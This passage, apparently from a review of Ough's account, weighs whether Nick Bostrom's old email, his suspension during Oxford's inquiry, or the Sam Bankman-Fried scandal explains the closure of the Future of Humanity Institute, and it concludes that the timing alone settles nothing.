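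Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure and was told it did not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this. Bostrom's account is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is not very strong. The university's denial could be true, but we have it from Bostrom, and a university that had just cleared him of racism would have been unlikely to tell him that it was closing his institute because of a racist email.

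Even then, the email could have hurt FHI indirectly. Oxford suspended Bostrom during the inquiry and forbade him to contact his colleagues or work for the institute. His staff wanted to know where FHI stood, but Ough was told that the university refused to talk to them because this was a matter for the director, whom it had suspended. So for about seven months, while FHI was running out of people, nobody could negotiate for it. Senior staff looked for ways to save the institute in these years, including handing its management to a chief executive, joining an Oxford college and leaving the university. Ough doesn't date these discussions closely enough to show whether the suspension ruined any of them. But the director's absence is unlikely to have helped, even if everyone who made the final decision ignored the email.

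It is harder to say whether FHI would have survived without the email. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, said at a farewell gathering in an Oxford pub that its closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The state of the institute by 2022 supports him. Bostrom said he had expected the faculty to let FHI "bleed out", and that the end came as a relief. On this view, the email may have affected only when and how FHI closed.

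The email was not the only scandal of the period. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was planning to spend heavily on longtermist causes, lost his business in late 2022 amid a vast fraud. FHI staff were among those who had travelled to the Bahamas to see him that summer, and Ough thinks his disgrace damaged the institute's reputation. Bankman-Fried's collapse fits the timing of the 2023 decision about as well as the email does, so the timing alone doesn't show that the email was to blame.
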